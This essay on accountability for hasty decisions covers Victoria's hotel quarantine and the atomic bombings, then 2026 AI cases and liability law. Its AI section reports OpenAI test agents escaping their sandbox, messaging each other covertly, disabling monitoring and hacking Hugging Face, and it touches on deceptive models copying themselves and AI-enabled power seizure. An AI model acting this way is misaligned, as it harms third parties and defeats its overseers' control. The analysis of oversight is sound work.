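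The person named as responsible for a decision has to be the one who really had the choice. In the case of the Flying Fish, that was President Adams, not Captain Little. A rule that only identified whoever signed the form would encourage ministers to have juniors sign it.

One of Coate's 81 recommendations was that the quarantine programme have clear lines of control and accountability. A written reason for using private guards might have helped just as much. An official could have written "private guards, because the police chief prefers it" and signed it in two minutes on 27 March. Anyone who had to sign that might have asked whether casual workers with little training could stop an infection from spreading, a question Coate found nobody had properly considered.

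Reasons are of little use if officials can destroy them, or give them only in a phone call that nobody notes down. Chris Eccles, the head of Victoria's public service, resigned in October 2020 after phone records showed that he had called Ashton on the afternoon of 27 March, a call he had not remembered when he gave evidence. The inquiry obtained those records only late in its work. In Denmark nobody could recover the prime minister's messages. Rules on keeping records therefore have to cover phones as well as official files, and there has to be a penalty for breaking them.

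A proposed British law would require officials to cooperate with inquiries and could make refusal a crime, as the Institute for Government explained in December 2025. Campaigners named it after Hillsborough, the football stadium where a crush in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 people and police falsely blamed other supporters. The duty would make records harder to hide, but it wouldn't require officials to create them and could even encourage them to write less, so it needs to be paired with a duty to record the reasons for decisions.

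These rules usually apply to the first decision, which may not be the most important one. The Conversation's *Hotel quarantine report blasts government failures* criticised the inquiry and the press for an almost obsessive interest in who had first chosen private guards. Victoria kept using them for a month after ministers learned that a guard at one hotel had tested positive. By then officials had time to think and evidence that the arrangement was failing, so they had much less excuse than on 27 March. A better rule would require a named person to decide in writing, after a week or two, whether to continue.

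## Judging a decision by its results: Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Officials rarely face blame for a decision that seems to have turned out well. On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later another on Nagasaki. The bombs killed an estimated 100,000 to more than 200,000 people. Japan offered to surrender on 10 August, and most Americans at the time judged the bombings by that result.

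### Three claims, and luck

Someone who calls the bombings right may mean that the decision was justified given what American leaders knew at the time, that it turned out well, or that the right people made it properly. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Suppose a mayor learns that there is a one in ten chance of a flood that would drown 100 people. Evacuating the town in a hurry will probably kill two hospital patients. Staying would kill ten people on average, so she is justified in ordering everyone out, even if the river then stays within its banks and the two patients die without anyone being saved. Had the chance of a flood been one in a thousand, the order would have been reckless, even if the flood had come and the town had praised her. If the law left the decision to the town council and she had time to call it, she acted improperly by deciding alone, whether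 or not the flood came.

People blame and praise each other for results that depend partly on luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the philosopher Bernard Williams called this moral luck and expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. Thomas Nagel, who wrote the other classic paper on the subject, imagined a lorry driver who neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver, just as careless, meets no child and gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver far more, which is hard to reconcile with another common belief, that nobody deserves blame for things outside his control.

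Williams's own example was a partly fictional Gauguin, who leaves his family to become a great painter without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, and that even success might not justify it to the family he left.

One reply is that results matter only as evidence of how well a decision was made. We seldom know how careless a driver was, so an accident makes us suspect the worst, much as voters learn from a hurricane whether a governor maintained the levees. If we knew that two drivers had been equally careless, we should blame them equally, even if only one had an accident. This seems right, but a reckless decision can also end well, so the Japanese surrender is weak evidence that the decision to drop the bombs was sound. For the same reason, the repayment of the bank bailouts is weak evidence that the bailouts were.

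### Who decided, and who was not asked

In 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small committee to advise him on atomic energy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war and a member of the committee, later wrote that he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that the bomb should not be used. Congress paid about $2 billion for the project, but officials told only a few of its leaders what the money was for. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, agreed to let officials keep the project secret from him. He became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Stimson gave him a full briefing thirteen days later.

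Stimson then chaired the Interim Committee, made up of senior officials, scientists who had helped run the project, and James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative. On 1 June it unanimously advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by houses. It had rejected a demonstration in an uninhabited place because a dud would have encouraged Japan and there were few bombs to spare. One member, Ralph Bard of the navy department, later changed his mind and asked for Japan to be warned first.

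Some of the project's scientists in Chicago disagreed more strongly. Their report, named after the physicist James Franck, proposed showing the bomb to the world on a "desert or a barren island". They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control of the weapon much harder. Stimson's four scientific advisers, among them Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they claimed no special competence in political or military questions. In July the physicist Leo Szilard gathered about 68 signatures for a petition to the president. Truman had already left for the Potsdam conference in Germany and never saw it, according to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of the official documents.

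Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision. Burr quotes Robert Norris's view that it was "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman did choose between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. Truman wrote in his diary at Potsdam that the target would be purely military. In an interview with Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, the historian Alex Wellerstein said this led him to doubt that anyone had briefed the president in detail. The order of 25 July also let the air force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so Nagasaki needed no new decision. On 10 August, after both bombings, Truman forbade any more atomic attacks without his express permission.

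The decision probably followed the rules of the time. Congress had declared war, the president commanded the armed forces, and Britain had given the consent that a wartime agreement required. Stimson also passed the scientists' objections on to his advisers. But nearly everyone he consulted had spent years building the bomb, and people outside the government could not object because the bomb was secret.

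### A million casualties

In 1946 the journalist John Hersey published *Hiroshima*, an account of the bombing's survivors that troubled many American readers. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the Interim Committee, suggested a reply. According to History News Network, McGeorge Bundy, the young son of a Stimson aide, wrote most of it from his father's memorandum. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and several senior officials edited the draft. The article came out in *Harper's Magazine* under Stimson's name, and newspapers across the country reprinted it.

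Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) called the bombings "our least abhorrent choice". He wrote that he had been told to expect "over a million casualties, to American forces alone" if the invasion of Japan went ahead. Casualties include the wounded and missing as well as the dead. No one has found a military planning paper from 1945 that gives his figure for the whole invasion, and the estimates that survive vary enormously:

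| Source | American losses | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Hoover, May 1945 | 500,000 to 1 million dead | Whole invasion |
| Joint War Plans Committee, summer 1945 | 193,500 casualties, including 40,000 dead | Kyushu, then the Tokyo plain |
| Joint Chiefs' paper, 18 June 1945 | About 31,000 casualties at most | First 30 days on Kyushu |
| Admiral Leahy, 18 June 1945 | 35 per cent of the troops | Kyushu |
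| Stimson, 1947 | Over 1 million casualties | Whole invasion |
| Truman, 1953 | 250,000 to 1 million casualties | Whole invasion |
| Truman, 1955 | 500,000 dead | Whole invasion |

The June figures come from a White House meeting at which Truman approved a 1 November landing on the southern island of Kyushu. *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (McFarland, 1945) records that the military chiefs thought it "wrong to give any estimate in numbers" for the campaign. They compared its first month to the fighting on Luzon in the Philippines, where there had been 31,000 casualties. Admiral William Leahy compared it to Okinawa instead. The casualty percentage he gave for Okinawa implied about 268,000 casualties in the planned landing force of 766,700 men, though nobody at the meeting did the calculation. Admiral Ernest King objected that Okinawa had allowed only a frontal attack, while Kyushu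 could be invaded from three sides.

The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein challenged the later casualty claims in a 1986 article about "a postwar myth". Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* cites his finding that the planning committee doubted anyone could estimate the losses accurately. But The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* reports evidence that Truman read a memo by former president Hoover and ordered his advisers to analyse its much higher figure. An army planner ridiculed Hoover's number, but by August the lower estimates looked optimistic because they had assumed about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu by November. According to the CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan*, analysts reading intercepted messages had already counted 300,000 in mid-June, and the number kept climbing.

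Truman therefore had good reason to fear a terrible battle, and he might well have used the bomb to save 40,000 Americans. The larger figure made the decision seem to have needed no thought. Malloy's *Four Days in May* points out that Stimson and others insisted after the war that they had been forced to choose between invasion and the bomb, though the choice was less clear in the spring of 1945. The first landing was still twelve weeks away when Hiroshima was destroyed.

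### What would have happened without the bombs

In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of what bombing had achieved, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war. Stimson cited one of the survey's reports in a footnote but omitted this conclusion. By the 1960s most experts accepted it, according to The New York Review of Books. The historian Robert Newman later argued that the survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders contradicted it. Even if the survey was right, Truman could not have read it in July 1945, and another twelve weeks of war would have killed a great many people through firebombing, hunger and fighting across Asia.

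Richard Frank, a historian of the Pacific war, makes the best case for the bombings. He told The Moscow Times (*Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat*) that the alternatives would have caused far more death and suffering, with no guarantee of when they would end the war. Japan was asking the Soviet Union to mediate, but in an intercepted July cable its foreign minister rejected anything like unconditional surrender. Frank also notes that the Japanese army wanted terms that would let it rise again, which no Allied leader could have accepted.

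Critics who focus on the surrender terms answer that the United States could have promised to keep the emperor on his throne. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, told Truman in June that silence about the emperor would prolong the war. Stimson's draft of the final warning to Japan allowed for a constitutional monarchy under the emperor's dynasty, and his assistant John McCloy reported that people who knew Japan saw "very little likelihood of acceptance" without that passage. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, opposed it, and the warning went out without it, though the emperor kept his throne after the surrender.

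Alperovitz argues that American leaders knew such a promise, together with a Soviet declaration of war, would probably be enough to bring about Japan's surrender, and that they wanted the bomb partly for its effect on Moscow. In his diary for May 1945, Stimson called the bomb a possible "master card" in diplomacy, a phrase that does not appear in his article. The diary shows that officials saw a diplomatic benefit, but not that they would have decided against using the bomb without one.

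Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian at the University of California, attributes Japan's surrender mainly to the Soviet Union, which declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day. This immediately ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation. The American chiefs had predicted in June that Soviet entry might prove "the decisive action". Hasegawa thinks that even the second bomb did not move the Japanese leaders, according to UC Santa Barbara. Sadao Asada, a Japanese historian, disputes this in Hasegawa and Asada's *Debating Hiroshima*. The emperor's words support both of them. In his broadcast to the nation, he blamed a "new and most cruel bomb", but in his message to the armed forces two days later, he mentioned the Soviet attack and left out the bomb.

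The bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came within three days of each other, so historians can't isolate the effect of either. What American leaders knew beforehand is easier to judge. They had reason to doubt that Japan was ready to surrender, and to think it would reject a warning without a promise about the emperor. They could have made that promise and waited a few weeks for a reply and for the Soviet attack, while keeping the bomb in reserve. People would have died during each week of waiting, but dropping the promise from the warning is hard to defend even on what they knew then.

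### An act no result could justify

In 1956 Oxford University gave Truman an honorary degree over the protest of one of its philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe. She argued in *Mr Truman's Degree* that choosing "to kill the innocent as a means to their ends is always murder". She accepted that, given the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender, the bombs had probably saved many lives, but held that this did not matter.

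Anscombe was not a pacifist. She thought an attack on a military target might be permissible even if the attackers knew it would also kill civilians, provided they did not aim at those deaths or take them lightly. Defenders of the bombings can point out that Hiroshima had an army headquarters and Nagasaki was a naval and industrial port. But the Interim Committee wanted a plant close to workers' houses for the "greatest psychological effect", and Stimson wrote of administering "a tremendous shock". If destroying a city was meant to produce the shock, the deaths of its people were part of the means.

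Many people reject a rule that forbids such an act no matter how many lives it would save. Anscombe replied by asking why so many lives were at stake, and she blamed the demand for unconditional surrender. Michael Walzer offers another answer, in which a politician with dirty hands can do the act and still admit that it was wrong, an admission Truman never made.

### What the public thought

Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. A *Fortune* magazine poll that autumn found that nearly a quarter wished their country had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. The respondents' country had just won a war, and some of them may also have been rationalising a decision that nobody could undo.

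By 1990 approval had fallen to 53 per cent, and it stayed between 53 and 59 per cent in Gallup's polls until 2005. In 2015 Pew found that 56 per cent of Americans thought the bombings justified and 34 per cent did not, while 79 per cent of Japanese thought them unjustified. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that another American survey that year found 45 per cent support, so the wording of the question evidently matters. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey that offered "not sure" as an answer. A third of people chose it, while 35 per cent called the bombings justified and 31 per cent unjustified. Among men, 51 per cent called them justified, compared with 20 per cent of women. Among people over 65, 48 per cent did, compared with 27 per cent of those under 30.

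People may approve of a new bombing even as approval of a past one falls. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could press on with a ground invasion, losing 20,000 soldiers, or destroy an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. A nuclear strike was preferred by 56 per cent, as they recalled in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power*. In another group, told that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred the bombing. A majority would still approve a nuclear strike that killed two million.

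Critics who repeated the experiment reminded people of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians in war. This reversed the result for conventional bombing, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (2019). In a real war, generals and human rights groups would presumably raise the same point if they knew about the attack beforehand, but in 1945 hardly anyone knew about the atomic bombings in advance.

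The experiment also gave people a firm figure for the deaths an invasion would cause, which Truman never had. Stimson's article gave its readers much the same thing, and anyone who believes that figure will find the decision easy to approve.

### Why the argument continues

The claim that dropping the atomic bombs turned out well depends on an estimate of what would have happened in the autumn of 1945 without them. Stimson himself supplied the first influential estimate, and for years outsiders had few documents to check it against. The government did not release its full summaries of the intercepted Japanese cables until the early 1990s, and Truman's Potsdam diary surfaced only after his death.

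Even then, the official account had powerful defenders. When the National Air and Space Museum planned a fiftieth-anniversary exhibition that questioned the decision, veterans' groups objected. Congress had not voted on using the bomb, but the Senate passed a resolution condemning the exhibition's script. The museum dropped nearly all of the planned exhibition and displayed part of the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima.

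Historians can still use papers written before anyone knew the result, such as Bard's dissent, the Franck report and the minutes of 18 June, to judge whether the decision was justified on what officials knew and whether they made it properly. These judgements came too late to help the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki or to affect Truman. According to Bernstein's *Why We Dropped the Bomb* (2005), Truman's defence of the bombings met little mainstream criticism while he was in office.

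## How fast AI decisions have been reviewed after the fact

Reviews of fast decisions about artificial intelligence can sometimes start within days, whereas historians waited decades for some of the main records on Hiroshima. In July 2026, outside researchers began reading the logs of an incident at OpenAI eight days after the company admitted responsibility. A review that starts this early could still affect what the company does next.

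### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's staff chose to keep running the tests that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though they did not choose the attack itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' traffic crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and approved a restart on 7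 July, but the leaders who handled the crash had not known about the agents' message board. Four days later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, but its first account gave little detail. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), published in Fortune, contrasts the two companies' accounts.

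In the full account, published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI says it tested the models with fewer safeguards to learn what they could do, and so what protection they would need. That is a good reason to switch off filters that stop a model from hacking, but it does not explain why nobody was monitoring the model's reasoning.

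OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI first planned for two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They started with 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

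OpenAI set the limits of the review. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the following week, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. It could remove almost any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their findings.

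The three reviewers had six days to read 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 each per day, and many were longer than *War and Peace*. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

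For a review that OpenAI arranged itself, the disclosure was good and the reviewers were fairly independent. But METR could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, and all seven questions it agreed to answer were about the agents and the test. None covered who had let the tests resume on 7 July or what those people knew, which a public inquiry would probably have examined first.

OpenAI imposed the first consequences on itself. It paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible because it requires staff to justify continuing. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop.

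On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and of making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Bonta began investigating after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He describes it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

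OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. Its claim to have been open about the incident is stronger, since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports of agents that disabled monitoring. If companies' own reports are used to sue them, other companies may publish less. But a court could also order OpenAI's staff to testify about decisions that METR was not asked to examine. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has yet tried the allegations.

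### Withdrawing two Anthropic models

The US government had also made a fast decision a month before the break-in. Early in June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced AI models before release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar everyone who was not a US national from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The ban included foreign employees of American companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later.

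Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company answered that other models on the market carried the same risks and that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

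The Commerce Department had a reasonable case for acting first. If criminals could get past the safeguards of such a popular product, each day of consultation would have given them more time, and the department could lift the ban later, as it did. But this justifies only a short ban followed by an explanation. Commerce did not have to win a vote to keep the ban in place, as an Italian government must to keep a decree in force, and outsiders could not check whether the danger had been real or what had changed by 30 June.

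The directive's legal basis was doubtful. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the rules a strained fit. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, but a model's future answers have not been released because they do not exist yet. Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have covered models directly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the directive was the compulsory approval that the executive order had disclaimed.

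Anthropic had not challenged the ban in court by mid-June, according to Gizmodo, and after 30 June it had little left to challenge. It was already asking a federal appeals court to suspend a Pentagon decision that labelled it a supply-chain risk, so it was willing to fight the government. There seems to be no court ruling on whether the June ban was lawful, and no published committee inquiry into it. A ruling in the first week could have changed a great deal, because the ban was easy to reverse. Instead, only the department that imposed the ban reviewed it, and Anthropic and its users bore the consequences.

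The testing framework that followed is even harder to review. According to Semafor, the administration completed it around 1 August and told a handful of companies that it would not be published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that even the companies that had seen it were largely relying on memory. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that after the June ban the framework was "voluntary" in name only.

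Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and sued on 1 September. The group objected in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress. It added in its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) that Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections for a related programme whose terms were also secret.

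The government agreed in September to produce documents but then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the White House cyber office withheld all 60 pages it had found, citing possible "grave damage to national security" among other grounds. Most of the records were messages naming the partners that could use a model before its release.

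Officials have a fair reason to hide those names, since hackers would like to know who has early access to a powerful model. The reason for hiding the framework itself seems much weaker, because it is a seven-page document that asks companies to volunteer, and companies that have not read it may well stay out. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the secrecy claims as of early November. A victory for Protect Democracy would let the public read the rules but would not settle whether they are lawful. Four days before the June ban, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability.

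### Checking a company's own verdict

In its August 2026 report on the risks its models pose, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as low, up from very low in its February report. The August report also discloses some embarrassing episodes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary by thezvi, lists a section about agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Another section covers the benefits of Anthropic's work at the frontier of AI. The company has long defended its pace by arguing that if careful developers held back, less careful ones would take the lead.

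METR reviews parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument about AI that automates research, with access to nonpublic material. It published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. This suggests that an outside reviewer can get a company to correct its account without formal power.

METR published both versions of its review, with appendices on its methods and the changes between versions. It also promised a further update if Anthropic's revised report materially affected its opinions. The May review came about three months before the August report and dealt with a different risk, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic was right to rate the risk from misaligned models as low.

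Anyone who reads only a published risk report has to trust that the withheld material supports it, which is a strong argument for letting some outsiders see that material.

METR's job here resembles an auditor's, but lenders and stock exchanges act on an auditor's opinion, whereas Anthropic could keep developing and selling its models whatever METR concluded. METR's need for good relations with the companies presumably applies here too.

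### What the reporting laws let a reviewer see

OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but some laws now make reporting mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act already require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to officials. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
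|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's financial regulator | The office's annual reports |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office | No routine publication |

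Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face under SB 53 depends on how the law defines an incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the law's categories. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way. If OpenAI did have to report the incident, the public might learn of it only as part of a total in a summary the following year.

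Europe's definition includes serious harm to property, but the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This gap is bad because developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside can, often with fewer safeguards.

The European law gives its reviewers much more power. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. Under the two state laws, officials mainly receive reports, and the attorney general can seek fines from companies that fail to file them. According to Axios, the federal framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

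The Decoder reported that after the break-in, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would help, but if companies still choose whom to invite, investigators will have the same reason to be tactful that Wijk and colleagues described. American air-crash investigators can examine the wreckage without the airline's permission. A law that gave AI investigators the same right, and let them question the staff who decided to keep a test running, would remove most of that pressure.

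## Deterrence as the point of accountability for AI decisions that cannot be undone

The Commerce Department could end its ban on Anthropic's models, but some decisions about AI would have effects that no later court or legislature could reverse.

### Decisions that nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible decision. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company that keeps them on its own computers can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did. Once the company publishes them, other people make copies that no order to the company can get back. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Publishing may still be a good decision, since it lets researchers and small firms use AI without depending on a few large companies.

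In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give reasons to doubt that a company could easily reverse a decision to hand AI research over to AI systems by switching them off. If current trends continue, they expect AI's total research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches that of human researchers, whose effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They think this would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At that pace, an inquiry as slow as Chilcot's would report after about 70 years' worth of progress. Staff who can't follow the research won't know which results to distrust, and a model that had hidden its aims during training might have copied itself elsewhere before anyone noticed.

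Some uses of AI could also change who has the power to object. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can desert them, but an army of machines that obeyed one leader would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that nobody could count on a later, more capable AI to restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it.

### The argument and its limits

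The case for concentrating on deterrence is that punishing the people who made an irreversible decision does not restore what it destroyed, and that approval means little when refusing would change nothing, as when the legislature votes on ferries it can no longer return. If both are true, accountability helps mainly before the decision, by making people who expect a penalty choose differently.

Even when an AI decision cannot be undone, some of the harm that follows from it can be remedied. Suppose criminals use a published model to shut down a hospital's computers. Nobody can recall the weights, but the publisher can pay for the repairs and compensate the patients. The patients may also want to know what the publisher knew, and they have a claim to the truth whether or not disclosure deters anyone.

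The second premise does not account for later decisions. A board that dismisses a chief executive for publishing a dangerous model prevents him from publishing its successor, and other companies can learn from the mistake. Neither effect helps if no later decision matters, as might be the case after a successful seizure of power.

The argument for deterrence is therefore strongest for decisions that allow no second attempt. For the rest, deterrence competes with other aims, such as getting companies to volunteer the truth.

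### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will hold back if

*G* < *p* × *s* × *L*

where *G* is its gain from going ahead, *p* is the probability of harm, *s* is the probability that a sanction follows the harm, and *L* is the size of the sanction.

Suppose a company worth $200 billion would gain $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain, so the company should not release it. A court could order it to pay the full $1 trillion, but the company could lose at most its $200 billion. Even if the court were certain to hold it liable, its expected cost would be 1 per cent of $200 billion, or $2 billion. It would release the model and expect to come out $3 billion ahead. If victims had only an even chance of proving their case, the company would expect to come out $4 billion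 ahead.

Most directors also care about their reputations and other people's lives, and some would turn down this bet. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that competition can favour whichever company or country takes the most shortcuts on safety.

### Four ways deterrence fails

The company in this example is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because it cannot pay what it would owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

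Shavell found that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose our company could halve the risk, to 0.5 per cent, by spending $1.5 billion on safety. Under strict liability this would save it only $1 billion in expected payments, so it would not spend the money. Under negligence it would escape liability altogether and save $2 billion, so it would spend the money. It would still release the model, even though the remaining expected harm of $5 billion would exceed its remaining gain of $3.5 billion.

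Negligence also requires victims to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that American courts would not count declining to build the system as such a precaution. He adds in the magazine Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. A company worth $200 billion would lose that amount whether the damage came to $300 billion or $3 trillion.

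Deterrence also fails when nobody would be left to impose the penalty. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave a country without working courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, the ordinary threat of a lawsuit applies to less than half of that harm.

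People who gain power from a decision may escape judgement for it. Coup plotters usually go to prison only if they fail, so their main worry is whether they will win. AI might let the winners stay in power much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore look for commitments that people would accept before they know who will win. For example, the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and wealth to a one in five chance of all of it. They would have to agree beforehand, because the winner would have no reason to sign.

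The public may also forgive a gamble that succeeds. The company's model does no harm 99 times in 100, and its customers would probably admire the result in those cases, much as most Americans approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945. A large enough penalty for failure would still make the company consider the hundredth case. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the law also has to penalize gambles that turn out well, even though voters and juries are least inclined to punish anyone for those.

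### Charging for the risk

A company can afford a penalty for taking a risk much more easily than a penalty for a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors have a one in four chance of discovering that the company released a model it knew to be dangerous, and the fine is $25 billion whether or not anything went wrong. The expected fine is $6.25 billion, which is more than the company gains from the release. If the company were liable only when a catastrophe happened, the liability would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the release, and the company doesn't have that much.

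It is hard to show that the risk was 1 per cent and not one in a million. Weil would rely on accidents that do happen. When an AI system causes a harm the company can pay for, and the same fault could have caused a catastrophe, he would let courts add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's losses, so that the company also pays for having risked the catastrophe.

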